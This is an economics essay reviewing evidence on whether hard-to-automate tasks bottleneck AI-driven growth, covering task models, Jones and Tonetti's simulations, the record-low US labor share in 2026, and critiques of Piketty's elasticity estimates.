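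Watching many industries also produces more false alarms. Chirinko and Mallick's industry estimates have a typical standard error of about 0.06. If the true σ were 0.9 in all 35 industries, errors of that size would put about two of the estimates above one by chance. A high estimate in one industry is therefore weak evidence, as the example of agriculture also suggests. A sustained rise in network-adjusted shares across the industries that build and power machines would be much stronger evidence, and it would not require estimating σ.

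## Do tasks that resist automation hold growth back, and can we see it?

In 1967 William Baumol explained why services such as schooling and live music keep getting more expensive relative to factory goods. Workers can change jobs, so a school has to raise pay about as fast as a factory does. The factory can cover the raise because each worker produces more every year. The school's workers don't, so it charges more. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it creates a Baumol bottleneck if people keep buying the services despite the higher prices. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

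Suppose productivity rises by 3 percent a year in manufacturing and not at all in care, and people at first spend half their money on each. Total productivity then grows by 1.5 percent a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two products is 0.5, manufacturing's share of spending falls to 32 percent after 50 years, and total growth falls to 1.0 percent. If the elasticity is 2, spending shifts toward manufacturing and growth rises to 2.5 percent over the same period.

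The same problem arises inside a single workplace. Software may read a medical scan in a second, but the patient still waits for someone to explain the result. This is why economists who study automation usually divide production into tasks rather than industries.

### Tasks in place of industries

Joseph Zeira built an early version of the task model in 1998. People do each task until someone automates it, after which machines are perfect substitutes for people in that task. The tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. Capital's exponent, a, is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. In the long run, output per worker grows at g/(1 − a), where g is the growth rate of TFP. With g at 1.3 percent, a rise in a from 0.35 to 0.5 would lift growth from 2.0 to 2.6 percent.

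That prediction doesn't fit the twentieth century, when automation continued for decades while growth and capital's share of income both stayed roughly constant. To explain this, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, propose that the economy also creates new tasks in which people have an advantage. In their model, automation lowers labor's share and new tasks raise it. But if capital is cheap enough relative to labor in the long run, machines end up doing everything. In a survey of task models, Restrepo separates two effects of automation on workers. It lowers costs, which raises output and so the demand for labor, but it also takes over tasks that workers used to do.

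Aghion and colleagues offer Baumol's explanation instead. They assume a cross-task elasticity below one, so tasks complement one another. As machines improve, their tasks become cheaper and take a smaller share of costs, which offsets the effect of automating more tasks. Growth and capital's share can then stay constant even when machines do nearly all tasks.

### How much free machines could add

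Write ε (epsilon) for the cross-task elasticity and Xᵢ for the amount of task i that gets done. Output is

Y = [Σ aᵢ Xᵢ^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1)),

where aᵢ is the weight on each task. In a competitive market, a task's share of total cost equals its share of the sum in brackets. With ε below one, the inner exponent is negative, so a task's term shrinks toward zero as machines do more and more of it. If some tasks become free and the remaining ones account for a share h of today's costs, the sum shrinks to h times its former size. Output therefore cannot rise by more than a factor of

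(1/h)^(ε/(1−ε)).

| ε | h = 98% | h = 60% | h = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.14 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.24 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.67 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 4.6 | 8,000 |

With ε at 0.5, output rises 1.67-fold if people still do tasks worth 60 percent of cost, and 20-fold if they do tasks worth 5 percent. The column for 98 percent corresponds to free software, since software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses this example and a more ambitious one in which AI does half of all paid work, worth a third of GDP, at no cost. In the second example, output rises by about 19 percent with ε at 0.3.

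These figures assume that nobody changes jobs. If AI took over half of all work, the people who used to do it could move into the other half. If they were as good at their new jobs as the people already there, the gain in that example would be about 48 percent instead of 19. If people did all the work before AI took over some of it, the exponent in the formula becomes 1/(1 − ε), which raises the 20-fold gain to 400-fold. There is still a ceiling, but it can be far higher than the one the usual formula gives.

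With ε at zero and workers free to move, the gain is 1/h. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies the law to office work and points out that the published estimates of h come from studies of how people currently spend their time, and that none measures the minimum human work the job requires. An accountant may spend half her day on things that a client would happily leave to a machine. This gap in the evidence is serious because the ceiling on the gain is most sensitive to h when h is small. At an ε of 0.5, lowering h from 5 percent to 2 percent raises the ceiling from 20-fold to 50-fold.

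### Measuring seventy years of automation

We can't infer how fast growth will be from the ceiling for a given set of tasks, because machines keep taking over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure that process in American data. They used the CES function for capital and labor to calculate how fast the capital-augmenting term, A, and the labor-augmenting term, B, must have grown to fit the records. For private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and B grew by 2.3 percent. A fell by 1.0 percent a year, which, taken literally, would mean that machines became less productive.

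The task model offers an explanation. When machines take over a task, the existing capital has to cover more tasks and the existing workers can concentrate on fewer. If tasks are complements, this looks like better labor and worse capital in the data, even if no worker or machine has changed. Let x be the automation rate, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Then

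growth of B ≥ baseline + x/(1 − ε).

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at given tasks, plus any improvement that helps all tasks equally. The inequality depends on the assumption that newly automated tasks use at least as much labor as the average human task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines. For example, multiplying large numbers is laborious for people, so firms had a lot to gain by automating it.

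No agency records how far firms have automated each task, so the researchers used OpenAI's Deep Research, a version of ChatGPT that searches for sources and writes reports. For each sector, it listed tasks that had been essential throughout the period and that people could in principle do, such as assembling engines or managing the factory. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals. Averaged over tasks, the estimated automated share in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means the share not yet automated shrank by 1.7 percent a year.

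With ε at 0.3, the baseline comes to at most 2.3 − 1.7/0.7, or about −0.1 percent a year. So almost all TFP growth must have come from machines improving faster than people:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × machines' lead.

Capital's share averaged 35 percent, which implies a lead for machines of at least 3.6 percentage points a year. The lead was at least 3 points in every sector studied and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing.

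In this model, a firm switches a task from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so productivity gains come only later, as the machines improve. To measure the total effect of automation, Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that capital's share would have fallen almost to zero, and 87 percent of TFP growth since 1950 would have been lost. For the car industry, with automation frozen in 1987, the loss is 57 percent.

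Both results change a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Machines' lead, points a year | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| ε = 0.3 (main case) | 3.6 | 87% |
| ε = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| ε = 0.3, automation rate halved | 0.1 | not reported |

All figures in the table are lower bounds. A loss of 134 percent means TFP would have fallen. The most worrying row is the last, which assumes ChatGPT overstated the automation rate by a factor of two. In that case, the evidence that machines improved faster than people nearly vanishes, and the baseline could explain almost all TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be than a 1950 graduate at inverting a matrix without a computer. The difference is probably small, but the baseline also includes better management and products, so this comparison is only a partial answer.

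In the January version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results. In that version, they estimated the machines' lead at 5 points or more and the lost growth at essentially 100 percent. They also marked the March version as preliminary.

One independent check gives no support to the ChatGPT series. Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson looked at reports on how automated American jobs were between 1999 and 2019. According to Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, they found no net change, though they warn that changes in how people use words could be hiding one. ChatGPT's estimates show the automated share rising from 72 to about 80 percent over nearly the same period. The two measures differ, however, because a task that machines have taken over completely may drop out of job descriptions, and a survey of jobs would then miss it.

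### Two simulated futures

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti added the research loop described earlier, with ideas getting harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated. They assume that new ideas improve machines much more than people, and that better machines take over more tasks. The two scenarios differ in how fast machines improve.

If machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 points, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. If instead machines everywhere improve as fast as in computer manufacturing, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, provided machines can eventually do every essential task.

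That condition makes little difference for a long time. Jones and Tonetti ran each scenario in three versions: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3 percent of tasks, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. If people keep 3 percent, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. Yet in the slower scenario, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

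Whether growth eventually explodes in the version where the human share shrinks toward zero depends on a measure of how strongly ideas, automation and output reinforce one another. Jones and Tonetti show that it is roughly

(0.5% + x/(1 − ε)) / 3%,

and growth explodes if this exceeds one. It is about 2 in the fast scenario. In the slow one their exact figure is 0.95, which means that growth climbs over centuries toward a steady 19 percent a year. By the rough formula, an ε of 0.33 instead of 0.3 would be enough to turn this into an explosion. So the model cannot settle what happens in the very long run, but small changes in ε have little effect on the next few decades.

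Later revisions also changed the faster scenario. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May, Jones (2026) has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040 rather than just under 10. The two versions of the model, both from spring, differ so much that its dates seem best treated as illustrations.

### Why AI might break the pattern

The slow scenario assumes that a long tail of human tasks will shrink only gradually, as it did in the past. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor replies in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that older machines each did one job, whereas AI now learns skills that carry over to other tasks. Robots with this ability could take over all these tasks at about the same time. Bayesian Investor expects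 such robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, and notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show such a change.

In the model, as long as capital's share is stable, output per person grows at about the baseline plus x/(1 − ε), where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With ε at 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year requires x to be about 20 percent, compared with 1.7 percent in the past. At that pace, the 19 percent of tasks that people still did in 2023 would shrink to 2 or 3 percent within ten years. This seems possible for office work, given how quickly AI has improved at it. For physical work, it depends on robots that can cope with ordinary buildings and people. Bayesian Investor's main evidence, the growing length of tasks that AI can complete, comes from computer work.

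Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the structure of the model. It has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, while real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. In the model, AI can improve itself only by raising output, which pays for more research of every kind. Coey also doubts that research would still produce ideas by the same rules once AI can search and combine earlier work.

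The point about self-improvement seems the strongest, because nothing in the data from 1950 to 2023 resembles AI improving itself. The bottleneck point is weaker than it looks. Firms have always had reasons to automate their most expensive tasks, so the historical automation rate already includes much of that effort.

Automation may also come in jumps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several adjacent steps without handing anything back to a person. Checking and handing over work takes time, so improving AI at one step may be worth little until it can also do the steps next to it. Then a firm may automate the whole chain at once. The firm would save money immediately, so Jones and Tonetti's result that switching adds nothing on the first day would not hold. Tasks that looked like a lasting bottleneck could stop being one within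 a few years.

Other models also allow explosive growth despite bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's results with those of Davidson and colleagues, whose model can produce an explosion if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the speed of automation.

Some economists who are optimistic about AI still expect bottlenecks to hold back growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. That is well above Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario and below their fast one.

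### What a flat capital share can hide

Automation and better machines push capital's share of income in opposite directions. In a 2024 paper that Jones and Tonetti build on, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed that the two forces can balance, so that growth is steady and the share constant even though automation is far from complete. In the simplest case, all tasks are equally important and machines are equally good at all the tasks they do. If m is the fraction of tasks that machines do, then

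capital income / labor income = [m/(1 − m)]^(1/ε) ÷ (effective capital / effective labor)^((1−ε)/ε).

In an economy where machines do half of all tasks, capital earns 40 percent of income and ε is 0.5, effective capital can rise 2.25-fold and machines can take over another tenth of all tasks. Effective capital counts improvements in machines as well as their number.

| Change | Output | Capital's share |
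|---|---|---|
| Machines go from 50 to 60 percent of tasks | +4% | 60% |
| Effective capital rises 2.25-fold | +29% | 23% |
| Both | +56% | 40% |

Someone who watched only capital's share would miss the change in the last row, where output rises most. Jones and Tonetti's history shows the same pattern. Between 1950 and 2000, the automated share of tasks rose from 33 to 72 percent by ChatGPT's count, while capital's share of income fell from 35 to 33 percent. Capital's share then rose to 42 percent by 2023, although the automation rate was slightly lower than before 2000.

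Task models disagree about whether automation outweighs the Baumol effect. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) assumes that machines improve by collecting data from the tasks they do. When tasks are complements, firms put more capital into the tasks where data are scarce, so machines keep improving at the edge of what they can do. Automation then spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect, and capital's share grows. Acemoglu and Restrepo's new tasks would lower the share again. A rising share is therefore consistent with several of these models, and a flat share is poor evidence that little automation is taking place.

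σ is hard to interpret for a related reason. Automation can leave the cross-task elasticity unchanged, but σ is higher because it also reflects the new tasks that firms give machines when wages rise. That is why Jones and Tonetti treat published estimates of σ as an upper limit on ε and choose 0.3. By July they had lowered ε to 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor. With the March data, this would put the machines' lead at about 2.9 points.

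How far σ exceeds ε depends on how good machines are at the next tasks to be automated. When the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it, capital's share of income settles at about 36 percent no matter how much capital accumulates, so σ approaches one even though ε stays at 0.3. If people always keep a few tasks, firms eventually run out of tasks to automate and σ falls to 0.3. If machines can do everything, σ becomes very large as they reach the last tasks. Since these cases look the same for decades, we could hardly tell them apart using an estimate of σ made today.

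The automation rate itself would be a more direct measure. ChatGPT's estimates of it may be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to undermine the historical results. But a rise from 1.7 percent to 20 percent would still be visible, as long as the errors stayed similar from year to year. Researchers would have to fix the list of tasks in advance and repeat the questions regularly, preferably with people checking a sample of the answers.

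### Prices and spending as signs of a bottleneck

Baumol's argument gives a reason to look at prices. If productivity rises 3 percent a year faster in one sector than in another, the price of the slow sector's product rises by about 3 percent a year relative to the other. By the same rule that applies to the incomes of capital and labor, the slow sector's share of spending then grows only if the elasticity of substitution between the two products is below one.

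A rising relative price shows only that a sector is slow. If the sector is also a bottleneck, its share of spending should rise too, because otherwise customers are switching away from it. Nordhaus applied a test of this kind to consumer spending. But spending shares change slowly. If the slow sector starts with 60 percent of spending, the elasticity of substitution between sectors is 0.5, and the slow sector's relative price rises 3 percent a year, its share reaches 67 percent after 20 years. Aging or rising incomes could easily shift health care's share of spending by as much.

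Prices in slow sectors are also unreliable. Statisticians measure much of government output by what it costs to produce, which largely rules out productivity growth by assumption. If AI let a public agency process twice as many claims with the same staff, the accounts might show no improvement.

The best recent data concern a fast-improving input rather than a slow one. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of private business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computers are now everywhere. They see this as a sign of weak links, because computing got cheaper faster than its use grew. The fall does suggest an elasticity below one, but its size is weak evidence of how far below. Suppose computing became ten times cheaper relative to everything else after 2000. If computers had kept to the same tasks,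 an elasticity of 0.3 would have cut their share from 4.3 to 0.9 percent. The actual fall to 3.0 percent fits an elasticity of about 0.84 if the tasks stayed the same, or 0.3 if computers took over many new ones, and the income data alone can't separate the two. Part of the fall may also reflect a shift of income from equipment to software, whose share has risen sharply since 2017.

Pay is another possible sign, since the people who do the remaining tasks should become more valuable as everything around them gets cheaper. Jones's slides give the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones thinks this is because software reads scans but does not do the rest of the job. For drivers, he expects AI to take over every task and wages to fall. Rising pay in an occupation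 that uses AI heavily is therefore a plausible sign of a bottleneck, although a shortage of training places would also raise pay.

Slow growth alone is a poor measure of whether tasks that resist automation hold growth back. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. He cites an estimate that American labor productivity rose by only 0.2 percent in the year to the end of 2025, after adjusting for how intensively firms used people and machines. But productivity would have grown just as slowly if most firms had barely begun to use AI.

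Economists may learn more about complementarity from breakdowns than from gradual improvements. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes a calculation by Jones and Tonetti for tasks worth 1 percent of GDP. Making these tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 percent, while making them a tenth as productive initially cuts it by 68 percent. That loss is for an ε of 0.2. It would be 39 percent at 0.3 and 8 percent at 0.5, so losses from failures depend much more on ε than gains from improvements do. Neely cites a faulty router in Arkansas that stopped flights across the United States in November 2026. Economists could in principle estimate ε from the output lost in such events. The estimate would probably be too low for forecasting growth, because an airline has no time to find substitutes during an outage, whereas an economy has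 decades to reorganize around the tasks machines still cannot do.

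## Does the falling labor share show that machines are replacing workers?

Workers in American nonfarm businesses received 52.7 percent of the sector's output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics. The previous low came one quarter earlier, as the bureau reported in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Higher profit margins, foreign competition and changes in how statisticians count research can all lower the share even if machines replace no one. The quarterly figure is therefore not a reliable warning sign by itself, although Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a falling labor share the "surefire marker" of firms adopting AI agents.

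### What fell, and by how much

News reports often call the Bureau's figure a share of national income, as in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) and *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). But national income covers the whole economy and subtracts depreciation. The Bureau divides labor compensation by the value added of nonfarm businesses, as Nordqvist (2026) correctly explains in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*. This sector leaves out farms, government, nonprofit institutions and homes whose owners live in them. The Bureau's measure of labor compensation includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn for their work.

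The Commerce Department publishes another measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy before depreciation is subtracted. That share fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which it is below half. This measure is lower than the Bureau's partly because it leaves out the self-employed.

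The Bureau's labor share series peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960. In a November speech reported by EconoTimes, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dated the lasting decline to 2001 and said it had been particularly steep over the past year. Small movements mean little because early estimates, such as the Bureau's first figure of 52.9 percent for the second quarter, can be revised.

Productivity has risen much less dramatically. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, up from a first estimate of 3.6 percent and the fastest since 2020. But it grew by only 2.4 percent over the whole year. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. In manufacturing, where robots are most common, it has grown by 0.3 percent a year since 2019.

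The labor share equals labor cost per unit of output divided by the price of that unit. Over the past year, hourly compensation rose 4.2 percent and output per hour rose 2.4 percent, so labor cost per unit rose 1.8 percent. The share fell because businesses' prices rose faster than that. Among nonfinancial corporations, labor cost per unit fell 0.8 percent and profit per unit rose 18.7 percent. Automation could explain these figures, but so could firms' decisions to raise prices.

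Workers can still gain while their share shrinks. Hourly compensation rose 0.7 percent more than consumer prices over the year. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) presents a model of competitive markets in which wages peak at a labor share that depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, more automation lowers the share and raises wages. For example, if output per worker rises 10 percent while the labor share falls from 60 to 57 percent, pay rises by 4.5 percent.

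Labor's share of national income has also fallen outside the United States. The OECD found declines in 26 of 30 developed economies between 1990 and 2009, with the median share falling from 66.1 to 61.7 percent (Conversable Economist, *Digging into Capital and Labor Income Shares*, 2015). A more recent review by Loukas Karabarbounis also documents declines in other countries and in various industries (abstract quoted in Jayakumar, *Capital versus Labor Share of Income*, 2026). Causes specific to the United States are therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline. Generative AI does not explain all of it either, because it did not exist during the period the OECD studied.

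### Depreciation, housing and research

The gross labor share is measured against total income, including the cost of replacing worn-out machines, while the net labor share excludes that cost. Suppose workers earn $60 of every $100 of output and $15 goes to replacing old equipment. Their gross share is 60 percent and their net share is 60/85, or 70.6 percent. Firms then switch to computers that last only a few years, so workers earn $56 and $19 goes to replacement. The gross share falls by 4 points, but the net share falls by only 1.5, to 56/81, or 69.1 percent.

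Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, measured capital's net share of income in the seven largest advanced economies from 1948 to 2010. Housing's contribution to that share rose from about 3 to 9 percent of income. The contribution of all other capital fell from 23 to 20 percent, dropping steeply in the 1970s and partly recovering later. Capital's gains over the whole period therefore came entirely from housing. Rognlie argues that this happened because land became scarcer and homes more expensive to build, while demand for housing did not fall much in response. Houses do not replace workers, so this is a strong argument against treating every rise in the capital share as a sign of automation.

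But it explains much less of the 2026 record. The Bureau's series excludes owner-occupied homes, and Rognlie's data end long before the recent fall. Rognlie also considers the gross share a better guide than the net share to how firms produce things. If software replaces travel agents but soon becomes obsolete, most of the income may go to the engineers who keep rewriting it. The net capital share would then barely rise, even though software had replaced the travel agents.

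The measured labor share also depends on how statisticians count research and software. Suppose a company adds $100 of value and pays its staff $60, including $10 to researchers. If statisticians count the research as an ordinary expense, the labor share is 60 percent. If they count it as an investment, the company has also produced a $10 asset, so its value added is $110 and the labor share is 54.5 percent. American statisticians now count research as an investment and have revised the figures for earlier years accordingly. The measured labor share therefore falls over time if companies devote more of their output to research and software. Barr says that changes in how the accounts assign income explain part of the decline, but that a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

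The estimate for the self-employed adds another error, because the Bureau assumes that they earn the same per hour as everyone else. Rognlie cites Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin, who find that this assumption probably exaggerates the fall in the American labor share.

### Profits, large firms and bargaining power

Firms with little competition can charge well above marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Suppose a firm's costs are 66 percent labor and 34 percent capital, and doubling its inputs doubles its output. Now suppose it raises its price from 1.10 to 1.20 times marginal cost without changing its technology or mix of inputs.

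| Where $100 of output goes | Price 1.10 times marginal cost | Price 1.20 times marginal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | $60 | $55 |
| Rental cost of capital | $31 | $28 |
| Profit above all costs | $9 | $17 |

When statisticians count all non-labor income as capital income, a fall in labor's share from 60 to 55 percent raises capital's share from 40 to 45 percent, even if machines and buildings earn a smaller part of output than before.

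Rognlie tried to separate these two kinds of capital income in American data by estimating what equipment, structures and land would have earned at normal rates of return and treating the remainder as markups over cost. The remainder accounted for most of both the fall and the recovery in capital's share outside housing. It may include returns on assets that the data miss, such as brands and organization, so the role of market power could be smaller than the remainder suggests. His finding that the value of equipment had not risen relative to income is more directly relevant, because it should have risen if cheaper machines had raised capital's share by replacing workers.

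Recent profits fit the same explanation. Phillips quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that nonfinancial corporations' rate of return on capital has been unusually high since the pandemic. An abundance of ordinary machines would tend to push that rate down, but better machines or greater market power could raise it.

The labor share can also fall when business moves to large firms that need few workers. If one firm has a labor share of 40 percent and an equally large competitor has 65 percent, the average is 52.5 percent. If the first firm grows to 60 percent of the industry, the average falls to 50 percent, although neither firm has changed how it produces.

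*The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Audoly, Guerin and colleagues, 2026) compares the fall since the pandemic with earlier ones. Their post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, puts the labor share 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. They found that the share's response to the business cycle and the contribution of shifts in activity were similar to those in earlier periods. Audoly told S&P Global (2026) that the share seems to be falling across all industries. A shift between industries is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though business could still be moving to large firms within each industry. The results show no sign of a new force since 2020, but AI could have had an effect too small or too recent to stand out.

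Weaker bargaining power would lower pay even if productivity stayed the same. Phillips notes that employers were competing hard for workers during the pandemic and that workers' position has worsened since. Bargaining can also affect how much capital firms use. Raval describes American cement plants where union contracts barred firms from dismissing workers replaced by new equipment. After imports surged, the plants dropped most of these rules, and both productivity and capital per worker rose. Machines did replace some workers there, but the change came from competition and contracts and may have required no new technology.

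### Trade and earlier automation

Imports can lower the labor share when labor-intensive production moves abroad. Raval reports that, between 1993 and 2010, American industries with one percentage point more exposure to imports had a payroll share 0.87 points lower. If the same relationship held across the whole economy, imports would explain about 85 percent of the fall in the payroll share over those years. That estimate is probably too precise, because differences between industries may not carry over to the whole economy, but other evidence also suggests a large effect. Raval doubts that trade will cause further large falls, since trade barriers were already low and China's rise was exceptional, which would make trade a much better explanation for the early 2000s than for 2026.

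The evidence that older automation replaced workers is weaker than one might expect. Cash machines took over bank tellers' main task, yet the number of tellers rose because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. When gas stations switched to self-service, they employed fewer people at the pumps but more in the shops next to them. Studies of local labor markets found that computers shifted employment from middle-skill jobs to high-skill and low-skill ones without reducing the total, while Chinese imports did reduce it. These studies mostly concern jobs, and the labor share could fall even if employment didn't change. Still, Raval concludes there is little evidence that automation lowered the overall labor share. This is consistent with the task models, in which cheaper machines can offset the effect of automating more tasks.

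### How much of the fall is due to AI?

The timing rules out AI as the main cause of the long decline. According to the chart in Phillips's article, the labor share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so at least 9 of the 13.5 points lost since 1960 were gone before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The recent acceleration of the decline is harder to explain, because AI spread at the same time as consumer prices surged and hiring slowed.

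Most analysts give AI a small role so far. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind the record-low labor share to a decade of older automation, cost cutting and capital spending (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). He thinks AI's main effect to date has been to concentrate gains in fewer firms. Fortune (2026) cites Morgan Stanley economists who call the cause of the productivity surge an open question, and an Oxford Economics brief suggesting that some companies blame AI for layoffs actually caused by overhiring. These are judgments rather than measurements, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a review of recent studies, finds the evidence on AI's current effects inconclusive.

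AI could soon lower the gross labor share without replacing anyone, because its hardware wears out or becomes obsolete so quickly. Roytburg reports that American net imports of the large computers used in AI servers have reached $450 billion a year, up from about $50 billion through 2023. If purchases stayed at that level and the servers earned just enough to pay for their own replacement, they would add about 1.4 percent to gross domestic income. With workers' pay unchanged, the economy-wide gross labor share would fall from 49.6 to 48.9 percent, while the labor share net of depreciation would stay the same. Analysts who saw only the gross figure could mistake the decline for automation.

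### Piketty's inference

Even if capital's share contained no monopoly profit and no errors, it would not reveal σ, because many combinations of σ and technical change fit the same shares. The economist Thomas Piketty nevertheless inferred a value of σ from them in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). In his model, the ratio of capital to income equals the saving rate divided by the growth rate. In Raval's example, an economy saves 12 percent of its income, so if growth slows from 3 to 1 percent, capital rises from 4 to 12 times annual income.

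The effect of a rise in K/Y on capital's share of income depends on σ, because the share is proportional to (AK/Y)^ρ. If capital starts with 25 percent of income and A is constant, tripling K/Y raises its share to 36 percent when σ is 1.5, but lowers it to 8 percent when σ is 0.5. Piketty's prediction that owners of capital would receive a growing share of income therefore required a σ above one.

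Piketty found that in rich countries the ratio of capital to income and capital's share of income both fell in the first half of the twentieth century and rose after 1980. He concluded that σ was between 1.3 and 1.6. Raval repeated the exercise for France, Germany, Britain and the United States and got 1.34.

The method assumes that A stayed constant, or at least moved independently of K/Y. Suppose that over 30 years K/Y rises by 40 percent and capital's share rises from 30 to 33 percent. If A is constant, σ is 1.4. But Raval cites an estimate by Pol Antràs that A fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percent a year in the postwar United States. If A falls by 1.4 percent a year in the example, effective capital per unit of output falls, and the same data imply a σ of about 0.48.

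Piketty also measured capital by its market value. If investors start to fear that the government will nationalize a factory, the factory's price falls, but it still has the same machines. Raval shows that K/Y loses its U-shape in all four countries when capital gains are excluded. In the three European countries, K/Y rose between 1910 and 1950, while capital's share was falling. This seems the most damaging criticism because it removes the pattern from which Piketty inferred σ.

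There is also a mismatch between his estimate and most others. Piketty's σ is a net elasticity, while most published estimates are gross. Rognlie shows that

net σ / gross σ = net capital share / gross capital share.

The net elasticity is always lower than the gross elasticity. Suppose an extra machine earns 10 percent of its price a year, and half of that covers wear. If adding more machines lowers the gross return to 9 percent, the gross return falls by a tenth, but the net return falls by a fifth, from 5 to 4 percent. In the United States, the gross capital share has been about 30 percent higher than the net share, so Piketty's range for the net elasticity corresponds to a gross σ of 1.7 to 2.1. The median of the 44 estimates Raval collected is 0.54.

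Piketty later put less weight on the production function. In an essay quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he stresses changing forms of capital and relations of power and property. He says that, under perfect competition, only an elasticity somewhat above one can explain the joint movements. Without perfect competition, changes in bargaining power or markups could move capital's share at any σ.

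### Capital in the 22nd Century

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In their view, capital and labor have been gross complements, so saving by the rich lowered the return on capital and raised wages. Once AI and robots can do all work, they expect capital and labor to become gross substitutes and capital's share of income to approach 100 percent. If people's incomes then depended only on their present wealth, the American Gini coefficient for income, which runs from zero (full equality) to one (one person has everything), would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75.

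One argument that labor has been a bottleneck is that growth in leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries, whereas without a bottleneck each advance in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently. This is good evidence against very easy substitution, but weak evidence against an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.25, because at that value growth would not visibly accelerate for a very long time.

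They also point out that inventors mostly try to save labor, which suggests that labor is still the scarce input. A shift in research toward saving capital might signal change earlier than the labor share would, but it would be hard to measure.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but argues that the share need not reach 100 percent. That would require either perfect substitution or capital that grows faster than labor indefinitely. Capital can grow that way only if the return on machines always exceeds depreciation plus the return savers demand. For AI hardware, Albrecht suggests depreciation of 30 percent, mostly from obsolescence, and a return to savers of 3 percent. If the return on machines fell below 33 percent, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

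The objection is correct about the logic, but obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than Albrecht implies. A chip becomes obsolete because a better or cheaper one arrives. The old chip still works, and a dollar of savings buys more computing than before. So the progress that raises the 33 percent hurdle also raises how much a dollar of new machinery can produce.

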